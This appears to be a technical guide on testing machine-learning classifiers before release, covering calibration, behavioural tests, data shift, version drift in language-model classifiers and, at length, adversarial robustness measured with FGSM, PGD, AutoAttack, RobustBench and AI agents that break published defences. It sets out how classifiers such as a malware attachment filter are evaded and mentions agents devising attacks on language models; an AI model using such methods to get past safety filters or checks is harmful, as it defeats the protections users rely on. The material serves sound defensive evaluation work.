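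A release gate could also check individual files, since every new error is a file that the old filter would have stopped, but a gate that allowed no new errors would block nearly every retrained model, because almost any retraining changes which errors a model makes. *CASPER* (2026) cites a case study of toxicity detection by Ma and colleagues, who recommended tracking slices of the data for this reason. One changed answer is too little to count as a regression, and an overall average can hide a regression. A team can still keep a short list of files that the filter must never miss.

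### Calibration

Many systems use the score as well as the decision. The attachment filter might quarantine files that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.5 and 0.95 to an analyst. A model is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies. For example, about 80% of the files that score 0.8 should be malicious.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the mismatch. The team sorts N test files into M bins by score, and calculates

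ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |yᵢ − sᵢ|, summed over bins i = 1 to M,

where nᵢ is the number of files in bin i, yᵢ is the share of them that are malicious, and sᵢ is their average score. The table gives an illustrative calculation for 10,000 files.

| Score | Files | Average score | Share malicious | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 9,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 600 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.012 |
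| 0.8 to 1 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.006 |

The total is only 0.027 because there are so many easy files. In the top bin, the average score is 0.95 but only 80% of the files are malicious, so the team should look at the bins as well as the total.

Binning can also hide errors completely. Suppose half the files in a bin score 0.4 and 60% of them are malicious, while the other half score 0.6 and 40% are malicious. The average score and the share of malicious files are both 0.5, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though the model ranks the two groups the wrong way round. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of such cancellation, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that the result depends heavily on the number of bins. ECE is useful for comparing two models on the same files and bins, but published figures may not be comparable.

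Like precision, calibration depends on how common malware is. If a model is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half malicious, 99% of the test files it scores at 0.99 are malicious. In live mail, where one file in a thousand is malicious, about 9% of files with that score would be. Pandey advises measuring calibration on recent data that resemble live traffic and changing the thresholds if the model is overconfident.

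### Behavioural and metamorphic tests

A held-out set contains whatever happened to arrive, so it may have few examples of a situation that the team cares about. Behavioural tests fill the gap with examples that people design. The best-known method is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, developed for language classifiers. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases that any acceptable model should get right.
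- An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer.
- A directional test changes an input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

Ribeiro and colleagues based the last two on metamorphic testing, an older method from software engineering. A metamorphic test checks a relation between the outputs for two or more related inputs. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for any of them, so the team can run such tests on millions of unlabelled files. The attachment filter's tests might include these:

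| Type | What the team does | The filter fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Scans 100 plain documents, each with a macro that downloads and runs a program | It misses any of them |
| Invariance | Renames "invoice.docx" as "report.docx" | Its decision changes |
| Directional | Adds the same macro to a harmless document | The score falls |
| Metamorphic, with several inputs | Puts three files into one zip archive | The archive scores lower than its most suspicious file |

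Testers still have to choose the changes carefully. Attackers often rename a program "invoice.pdf.exe" to make it look like a document, so a filter that reacts to that change is working properly.

In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList, their method for testing a model's behaviour, on sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and found failures that did not show up in accuracy figures. All three classifiers got at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" wrong. Google's classifier changed its answer in 21% of cases when only a place name changed. In a separate trial, NLP practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

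Those services have changed since, but the method still applies. A service that fails on 90% of the test sentences of one type may fail on a smaller share of customers' messages, because the testers wrote the sentences to expose a weakness and customers may rarely write that way. Such a test is best at showing that a specific fault exists, or that an old one has come back.

### Corrupted and shifted data

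ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted copies of ImageNet photographs, is the standard test of how well an image classifier tolerates corruption. It covers 15 types of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, each at five levels of severity. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) also uses two newer sets, ImageNet-C̄, which adds ten types, and ImageNet-3DCC, which has 12 that imitate distortions in a three-dimensional scene.

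The largest models now do well on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a corruption error of 19.6 (lower is better) for the DINOv3 model, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2, and 30.0 for Google's SigLIP 2. On undamaged photographs, however, SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3, at 89.1% compared with 88.4%. A release check based only on ordinary accuracy would therefore have favoured SigLIP 2 over DINOv3, despite its higher error on damaged images.

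Small models do worse on the newer sets. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small classifiers at the highest severity, and their average accuracy was between 41% and 51%. Accuracy varied widely between types of damage. One classifier recognised 66% of images with "brownish" noise, but only about 16% of those with errors in the stored bits. An organisation should therefore test its classifier on the types of damage that occur in its own inputs. For the attachment filter, that might mean truncated files and documents converted by another program.

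Training on one kind of corruption may not make a model robust to another. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained models on photographs with patterned masks laid over them. The models became more robust to masks of new shapes, but not to masks in new colours. If a team adds its test corruptions to the training data, a better score may only show that the model has learned those corruptions.

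Shifted data are real inputs from a different source or period. Joyce and colleagues built such a test from 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, had detected at first. They report that the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.572. Part of the fall comes from the mix of files, because malware made up half of the ordinary test set but only 2% of this one, and precision drops when malware is rare. But the share of pairs in which a harmless file outscored a malicious one, which doesn't depend on the mix, also rose from 0.3% to 4.6%.

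These files had evaded other products, but nobody had designed them to evade the model being tested. An attacker who can try many edits against that model will evade it much more often, so a good average result on corrupted or shifted data is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

An image classifier's worst-case accuracy can be much lower than its accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 11 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers built to resist attack. The models correctly classified 70% to 79% of a sample of 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their accuracy fell to between 39% and 54% when a program searched for the most damaging change to each photograph. The program could change each colour value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which is far less visible than heavy blur or fog.

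### Language models as classifiers

A team can also build a classifier without training a model, by sending each message to another company's language model with a prompt such as "Is this message phishing? Answer yes or no". The team may have no training set to check, but it still needs a labelled test set. If the vendor returns only the answer, the team also has no score to calibrate and no threshold to adjust.

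In such a system, editing the prompt is a release, and so is any change the vendor makes to the model, which can happen without the team's knowledge. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives the example of a program that asks OpenAI for "gpt-4o". This name is an alias, which the vendor can point at a newer version at any time. The name "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one fixed version. Asking for the fixed version, called pinning, lets the team decide when to change, but only while the vendor keeps that version available, so the team will eventually have to test a replacement.

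A new version of a model can be better on average and still get some answers wrong that the old version got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each such change a negative flip. They compared old and new versions of several openly available language models, each set to always give the same answer to the same question. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. A classifier may have fewer negative flips, since labelling messages is easier than writing programs, but the team needs to test the new version to find out.

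The form of the answer can change too. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual comparison of several of Anthropic's Claude models, in which some versions added explanations when the prompt asked only for code, and another wrapped its output in extra data. If a phishing classifier begins to reply "Yes, this looks suspicious", a program that accepts only "yes" may treat the reply as an error and deliver the message. The test should therefore run the whole system, including the code that reads the answer.

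The remedy is a fixed regression set, a collection of labelled inputs that the team runs again after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes building it from the most important uses and from past failures. The tests should run automatically whenever the vendor, the model version or the prompt changes. They should also run after major changes to any documents the system looks up. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running them even after minor version changes, and monitoring live results, because a vendor may make unannounced changes.

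Many language models give different answers to the same input from one run to the next, which makes these tests harder to interpret. In the comparison of Claude models, a database function that one model wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests that the vendor had silently changed its infrastructure, but random variation could also explain the failure, and a single failure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

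To distinguish the effect of a prompt edit from random variation between runs, the team can first run the unchanged system twice. Suppose that between these two runs on 500 messages, 12 correct answers become wrong and 12 wrong answers become correct. If 15 become wrong and 11 become correct after the edit, there is no sign the edit did harm. If 40 become wrong and 15 become correct, the McNemar statistic is 11.4 and chance is a poor explanation.

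Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise further. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated the smallest difference between two models that a test with 164 programming problems can detect, if the models solve about half of them. The difference must be about 11 percentage points if the models are tested on separate sets of problems, about 8 if they are tested on the same set, and only 2 to 4 if results on the same set are also averaged over repeated attempts. For a small regression set, repeating each question may therefore be cheaper than labelling more messages, although this can't make up for kinds of message that the set leaves out.

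## How resistance to attack is measured

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every change the threat model allows. If even one allowed change leads to a wrong answer, the input counts as a failure. For N test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, a classifier f and a set S of allowed changes δ,

robust accuracy = (1/N) × Σ (1 if f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in S, otherwise 0).

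Clean accuracy is calculated the same way as robust accuracy, but with no changes to the input allowed. Since S, the set of allowed changes, includes leaving the input alone, robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy.

For images, the set of allowed changes, S, usually contains every change that alters no colour value by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. An ℓ₂ limit instead caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so one value can change a lot if the others change little.

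Recall is more useful than accuracy for the attachment filter because the attacker alters malicious files and usually has no reason to make harmless ones look malicious. Suppose the filter catches 1,900 of 2,000 malicious test files, and testers then manage to alter 1,200 of those 1,900 so that they get past the filter and still work. Robust recall is at most 700 / 2,000, or 35%, while the false-positive rate is still 0.1%.

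### Why small changes add up

The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

If an attacker changes each feature xᵢ by δᵢ, a linear classifier's score changes by Σ wᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ is the feature's weight. If each change is limited to size ε, the score increases most when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, which raises the score by ε × Σ|wᵢ|.

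A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. If every weight has size 0.02 and ε is 0.1, the score can shift by at most 0.1 × 784 × 0.02, or about 1.57. Suppose the score is the log-odds of the positive class and starts at 1.5, a probability of 82%. The worst change lowers it to about −0.07, which changes the predicted class even though no single pixel shifts the score by more than 0.002.

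Random changes of the same size almost cancel out. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.1 at random, the standard deviation of the shift in the score is 0.1 × 0.02 × √784, or 0.056. The score of 1.5 is then nearly 27 standard deviations from zero, so a tester could try a million random changes without finding one that flips the score's sign. With n equally weighted inputs, the worst shift is √n times the standard deviation of a random one, which is 28 times for this image and about 388 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

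Testers can calculate a linear classifier's robust accuracy exactly, because an input stays correctly classified if its score is on the correct side of zero by more than ε × Σ|wᵢ|. Deep networks have no simple formula like this, so testers have to search for input changes that cause errors.

### One-step and repeated gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the linear calculation to a network:

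x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

L is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Very close to x, a network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient, so FGSM moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Further from x, that direction may no longer be the harmful one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

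xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns any pixel that exceeds the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.03 and a step moves it to 0.54, the projection returns it to 0.53. Testers often repeat the search from several random starting points and count the input as a failure for the classifier if any run succeeds.

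An attack's settings can weaken its search without anyone noticing. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses steps of a tenth of the budget ε, so its shorter attack of 20 steps could cover twice the budget. Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps*, used 20 steps of 0.01 to generate training examples. Those steps can move a pixel by at most 0.2 in total, so without a random start the search couldn't reach the edge of two of the budgets they tried, 0.25 and 0.30.

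Training on such examples is called adversarial training, and it is the most widely studied defence. It looks for model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

In adversarial training, projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks the current model to approximate the highest loss that an allowed change to each input can cause. Training then updates the model to lower its loss on the altered inputs. Each example needs a new attack at every pass, so 20-step PGD adds about 20 gradient calculations to the usual one.

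### Why a failed attack proves little

Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the model on the altered input, but a failed attack shows only that one search found no input that causes a mistake. Another attack might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, the documentation for the public ranking of robust models, give a small example with 50 images. The model gets 46 of them right, or 92%. A simple PGD attack lowers its accuracy to 58%, and an improved version lowers it to 54%, or 27 images. Another attack then fools the model on one of those 27, which leaves 52%. The model was the same throughout, and only the search improved. (A sample of 50 is also very small. On the full test set of 10,000 images, the standard set of attacks leaves 59.53%.)

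The error can be far larger if a defence makes the gradient useless, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose a team protects the linear classifier by rounding every pixel to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. FGSM then returns the original image, and the measured robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy. But adding 0.1 to a pixel raises its rounded value by 0.1, so the worst change still moves the score by 1.57. A tester can find that change by running the rounding step as normal but leaving it out when calculating the gradient.

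Masking can also be accidental. A very confident network may assign probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Warning signs include a one-step attack working better than a repeated one, an attack that doesn't use gradients working better than one that does, and examples made against a different model fooling the tested model more often than examples made against the tested model itself.

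Weak tests still appear in current work. Bouras and colleagues tested their hardened digit classifier with FGSM, once using examples made against that model and once using examples made against the unprotected original. Neither test shows how well the model would resist an iterative attack.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed using knowledge of the defence being tested. The tester works out which component makes ordinary attacks fail, then changes the loss, the gradient calculation or the search to get round that component. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that a defence's code is more useful for this than the paper describing it, because the description is imperfect.

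By one count, later analysis has shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated a group of defences that mostly relied on masked gradients. Carlini and colleagues count eight defences in this group, while Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, counts seven, all from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more. By then, some developers were running adaptive attacks on their own defences, but these attacks were too weak to reveal the flaws.

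These counts don't give the failure rate for all defences, because the attackers chose their targets. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran a broader check, retesting more than 50 published models with one fixed set of attacks. According to Talluri, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, often by more than ten percentage points.

Defences that use randomness are also difficult to test. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, removes it with an image-generating model, and then classifies the result. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests of this method had used incorrect gradients and only one random run per image. When both were corrected, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several runs. For example, if an altered image fools the system in 40% of runs, a single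 run has a 60% chance of recording it as safe, but an attacker who sends it ten times has a 99% chance of getting through at least once.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench ranking

Croce and Hein's set of attacks is called AutoAttack, and *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes how it works. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody can make a model look safer by tuning them badly:

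- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary training loss.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a loss based on the gaps between the model's scores for different classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients.

An input counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The attacks often fool a model on different images, so the combined accuracy can be much lower than the accuracy under any single attack. If a model classifies 60% of images correctly under each of two attacks but only 45% correctly under both, its robust accuracy is at most 45%.

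The DLR loss deals with one kind of gradient masking. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 would leave its answers the same, but its probabilities would round to 0 or 1 and the gradient of the usual loss would vanish. DLR divides one gap between scores by another, so the multiplication cancels out. But the formula needs a third-highest score, so a team can't use it unchanged on a two-class filter.

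RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for them, from AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. These are the leading results:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench ranking has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The first model trained with PGD, from 2018, has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The newest CIFAR-10 entries, including the leader, date from 2024. The leader's developers trained it using 300 million artificial images. Small differences between neighbouring models mean little. On ImageNet, for example, RobustBench uses 5,000 images, and the top two models' results differ by only six images.

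Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who built the leading CIFAR-10 model, doubt that anyone can reach 100% robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they predict that it will level off near 90% as models and training sets grow. A small study in which people looked at the altered images that had fooled the model suggests that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some changes within the allowed limit alter a picture so much that it no longer matches its label.

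Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points across the four tests in the table.

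Bunzel names a different CIFAR-10 model as the most robust, with 75.28%. That is its AutoAttack result, and an adaptive attack has since lowered it to 73.10%. The model adds a component called MeanSparse to the current leader. RobustBench includes other additions of this kind, and three of them follow the same pattern:

| Addition | Original model | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, lowest known |
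|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on an earlier model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In each case, the addition appeared to help under AutoAttack, but a tailored attack pushed the result below the original model's. For the neural ODE block, testers made adversarial examples against the original model and tried them on the new one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports a gain of 4.99 points from another such addition, tested on a smaller network against several standard attacks. A team should look for results from an attack aimed at the added component before relying on a gain like this.

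RobustBench limits this problem by restricting which models it accepts. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation process while classifying. Croce and colleagues say that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. A team whose own system breaks one of the rules, perhaps by rounding its inputs, shouldn't rely on AutoAttack alone.

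### Evaluation by AI agents

RobustBench describes adaptive evaluations as useful but very time-consuming and, by definition, impossible to standardise. Several research groups have therefore tried to automate them.

AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can break published defences without human help. Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers and found 211 that described varied defences and came with code. They could run the code from only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Those 46 papers gave them 51 real defences, and they added 24 cleaner versions written as student exercises.

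An agent gets the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on these is less than half its clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues split the task into four steps, and in March 2025 their best agent on real code, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far on the 51 real defences:

| Step | Defences completed |
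|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make it possible to calculate gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack (FGSM) | 13 |
| Carry out a repeated attack (PGD) | 11 |

The agents had most trouble with the work that needs an expert. In one case, the agent invented a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found a proper fix. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

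In the final version of the paper, published that July, Carlini and colleagues reported that an agent based on Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that a group of agents together broke 37%. The same group of agents broke 87% of the student exercises, so success on tidy code is a poor guide to success on real code. These figures probably understate what agents can do now, because models have become much better at programming since then. Some of the recorded breaks could be overturned, though, because the researchers may have run those defences with poor settings.

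Other tools automate narrower parts of the job. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and Balogh, 2026) searches over attack types, budgets, step counts and restarts to attack agents that play video games. On Atari games, the search roughly doubled the damage done by the baseline attacks, from 0.497 to 1.034 on the paper's scale, so a tester with badly chosen settings would have greatly overestimated those agents' robustness. Talluri's AUTO-ART checks for gradient masking before running slower attacks. It was right in 92% of the cases it flagged, but that figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, and proposes such attacks as the minimum test for any new defence.

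### Proofs and randomized smoothing

Verification tries to prove that no allowed change to a given input can alter the classifier's answer. The share of test inputs that are correctly classified and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

A simple way to verify a network is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take if every pixel can change by up to ε. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the answer can't change. The method is safe but often too cautious, because it treats the units as independent. Suppose two units both equal the input x, and the final score is the first minus the second plus 0.1. The score is always 0.1. But if x can change by up to 0.1 either way, treating the units separately gives a range of −0.1 to 0.3, so the method can't prove that the score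 stays positive.

RobustBench lists one verified CIFAR-10 model, from 2020. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its robustness is unresolved for only about 40 of the 10,000 test images. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, because its developers trained a small network to be easy to verify. The leading model's 73.71% is an upper bound, with no comparable proven lower bound. Verification software can also contain bugs, and Talluri cites a study that found some in three established tools.

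Randomized smoothing, for which Cohen and colleagues proved the guarantee below in 2019, works with much larger networks. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the underlying model gives that answer with probability p, and p is more than a half, no change with an ℓ₂ size below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

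can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is therefore about 0.64, which is more than the ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10.

The formula comes from the worst possible underlying model, which has a flat boundary between the two answers. Moving the input a distance r towards the boundary lowers the probability of the original answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is above a half if r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

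The main drawback is computing time, since the team has to estimate p by running the model many times. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the team can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 1.91, but a service that receives a million inputs a day would need 100 billion model runs a day. More noise allows a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the inputs harder to recognise, so p and clean accuracy tend to fall.

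The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier and only the stated kind of change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ₂ size of about 1.74. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.64 covers changes of only up to about 3/255. The guarantee also doesn't cover rotating an image, which can change it by much more than 0.64.

### Limits for files, text and tables

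Even for images, a numerical budget excludes some changes that a person would hardly notice. Zimmerli and colleagues cite work in which shifting the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images, without changing their brightness, cut accuracy to below 10%. Rotating or moving an image can also fool strong models. Talluri summarises a study by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing.

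Robustness to attacks of a limited size may not carry over to natural damage. Adversarial training helps on average across all types of damage, but in an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model recognised 74.4% of images with heavy fog, while three adversarially trained models recognised between 22.0% and 38.8%.

For the attachment filter, the team needs a list of permitted edits instead of a budget. An attacker might add unused data, rename an internal section or change the order of independent instructions. Testers check that an altered program still works by running it and the original in an isolated environment and comparing their behaviour. If an attack produces 400 altered files that pass the filter but 250 of them no longer work, only the other 150 count as evasions.

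A test that changes only the filter's measurements of a file, and not the file itself, can overestimate or underestimate how easy the filter is to evade. It might report an evasion after reducing the number of scripts from three to zero, even though the program can't run without them. It might also miss evasions that edit parts of the file its list of changes leaves out. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which attackers turned changes to the measurements into working malware that a classifier labelled harmless.

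The calculation for a linear filter also depends on which edits are permitted. If an attacker can add things to a file but can't remove them, only features with negative weights help the attacker, because raising those features lowers the file's suspicion score. If there are ten such features, each with a weight of −0.2 and able to rise by at most 1, the score can fall by at most 2. If the filter had no negative weights, additions alone could never get a malicious file through.

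In tabular data, each column needs its own rule for how an attacker can change it. Someone making a fraudulent payment can choose the amount and the time, but can't easily change the age of the account. Related fields must also agree, so a total has to equal the sum of its parts. Some changes cost the attacker money. For example, splitting one payment of $5,000 into 50 payments of $100 may avoid detection, but it adds fees and delay.

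For text, testers often limit how many words or characters an attack may change. This limit doesn't ensure that the meaning stays the same, since adding "not" changes only one word and can reverse it, so people also need to check a sample of the altered messages. If an attack removes the request to the victim from a phishing message, the result shouldn't count as an evasion even if the classifier passes it.

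### Black-box tests and query limits

A black-box test measures what an attacker without access to the model could achieve with a limited number of queries. It runs against the whole service, including file unpacking, input preparation and thresholds, which a test of the model alone may leave out.

Black-box attacks are also a check on white-box results. Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free searches can break many defences, although attacks with full access usually do better. The robust accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All, a defence on RobustBench, fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when testers added further attacks, including 30 restarts of Square Attack.

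The test plan has to specify what the attacker sees. If the filter returns a score, the attacker can tell whether an edit helped even when the file is still blocked. If it returns only "blocked" or "delivered", most failed attempts give no hint of what to change next. The plan should also specify whether the attacker has a similar model to practise on, since examples made against that model may work on the filter even if the attacker has never queried it.

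Here is an illustrative set of results for the attachment filter:

| Attacker's access | Robust recall |
|---|---|
| No changes to the files | 95% |
| 10 queries per file | 90% |
| 100 queries per file | 74% |
| 1,000 queries per file | 52% |
| Full access to the model | 35% |

If the mail provider closes an account after 100 blocked attachments, the relevant figure for an attacker with one account is 74%. An attacker with ten accounts has 1,000 queries, and the figure is 52%. The query limit offers no protection against someone who can copy the filter and test files offline. The test can't show how often attackers have each kind of access.

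### Curves of accuracy against attack strength

A single budget can give a misleading comparison between two models. In this illustrative example, the better choice depends on how much the attacker can change:

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 88% |
| 2/255 | 80% | 78% |
| 4/255 | 55% | 66% |
| 8/255 | 15% | 44% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 12% |

A team that tested only at 2/255 would choose Model A, and one that tested only at 8/255 would choose Model B. Plotting the full curve for each model shows where the two curves cross, and the team can then judge which budgets are realistic.

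The curve can also show that a test is faulty. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. If measured accuracy does rise, the search at the larger budget missed changes that work. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a ten-class model still scores 40% at that budget, on a test set with equal numbers in each class, the attack is faulty.

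A second curve plots accuracy against the attack's effort, measured in steps, restarts or queries, at a fixed budget. Suppose accuracy is 60% after 20 steps, 55% after 100 and 54.8% after 1,000. More steps of the same attack would probably achieve little. If accuracy were 60%, 50% and 41%, the search would still have been making progress when it stopped, and the team should not report 41% as the model's robust accuracy. A flat curve doesn't show that other attacks would fail, because the curve also flattens when masked gradients stall the attack.

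## Putting attack tests into the release pipeline

Measuring robust recall protects users only if a poor result can stop a release. If the release gate compares models only on unaltered files, it can approve a new filter that is much easier to evade than the current one.

### When the more accurate model is the worse choice

Here are illustrative results for two versions of the attachment filter, both set to flag 0.1% of harmless files:

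| Model | Recall on unaltered malicious files | Recall on files altered to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 95% | 70% |
| Candidate | 96% | 40% |

An accuracy gate promotes the candidate. Suppose attackers have altered 200 of the next 1,000 malicious files. The incumbent catches 760 of the 800 unaltered files and 140 of the 200 altered ones, or 900 in all. The candidate catches 768 unaltered files and 80 altered ones, or 848 in all, so promoting it lets through 52 more malicious files.

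The choice depends on how common altered files are. If the candidate gains g on unaltered files and loses l on altered ones, the two models catch equally many when the altered share is

g / (g + l) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.30), or about 3.2%.

Below that share the candidate catches more, and above it the incumbent does.

The break-even share is sensitive to small errors in g. If the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, the break-even share could be from 0.7% to 5.7%. Teams also rarely know the real share of altered files, and it can change after a release. Altering a file raises its chance of getting past the incumbent from 5% to 30%, and its chance of getting past the candidate from 4% to 60%. Attackers would therefore have more reason to alter their files once the candidate was in service, so the share seen under the incumbent probably underestimates the share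 after release.

An update can make a real model more accurate on ordinary inputs but much less accurate under attack. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, took an attack-resistant CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it further on ordinary images, using a method meant to stop updates from introducing new mistakes. In the most extreme case, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 94.7% while accuracy under attack fell from 59.4% to 16.0%. With those figures, the original model would be more accurate overall if more than about 15% of inputs were attacks.

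Sometimes it hardly matters that accuracy with and without attacks favors different models. Another model tested had lower accuracy than the original classifier on unaltered images (85.3% against 87.1%) and slightly higher accuracy under attack (60.6% against 59.4%). It would be the better choice only if attackers altered more than about 60% of the images. A release gate therefore needs to weigh both results, and a small loss of robustness shouldn't automatically block a release.

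### A threat model for each product

The team should write down the threat model before choosing an attack. An X-ray classifier that receives images only from a hospital's own scanners may need tests for noise and poisoned training data more than for evasion. Evasion tests matter more for a mail filter, which receives files directly from people trying to get past it.

The attack on the filter has to use permitted edits to files, not a small perturbation budget. Defences can also be designed for the wrong kind of change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that most defences with guarantees assume a small change.

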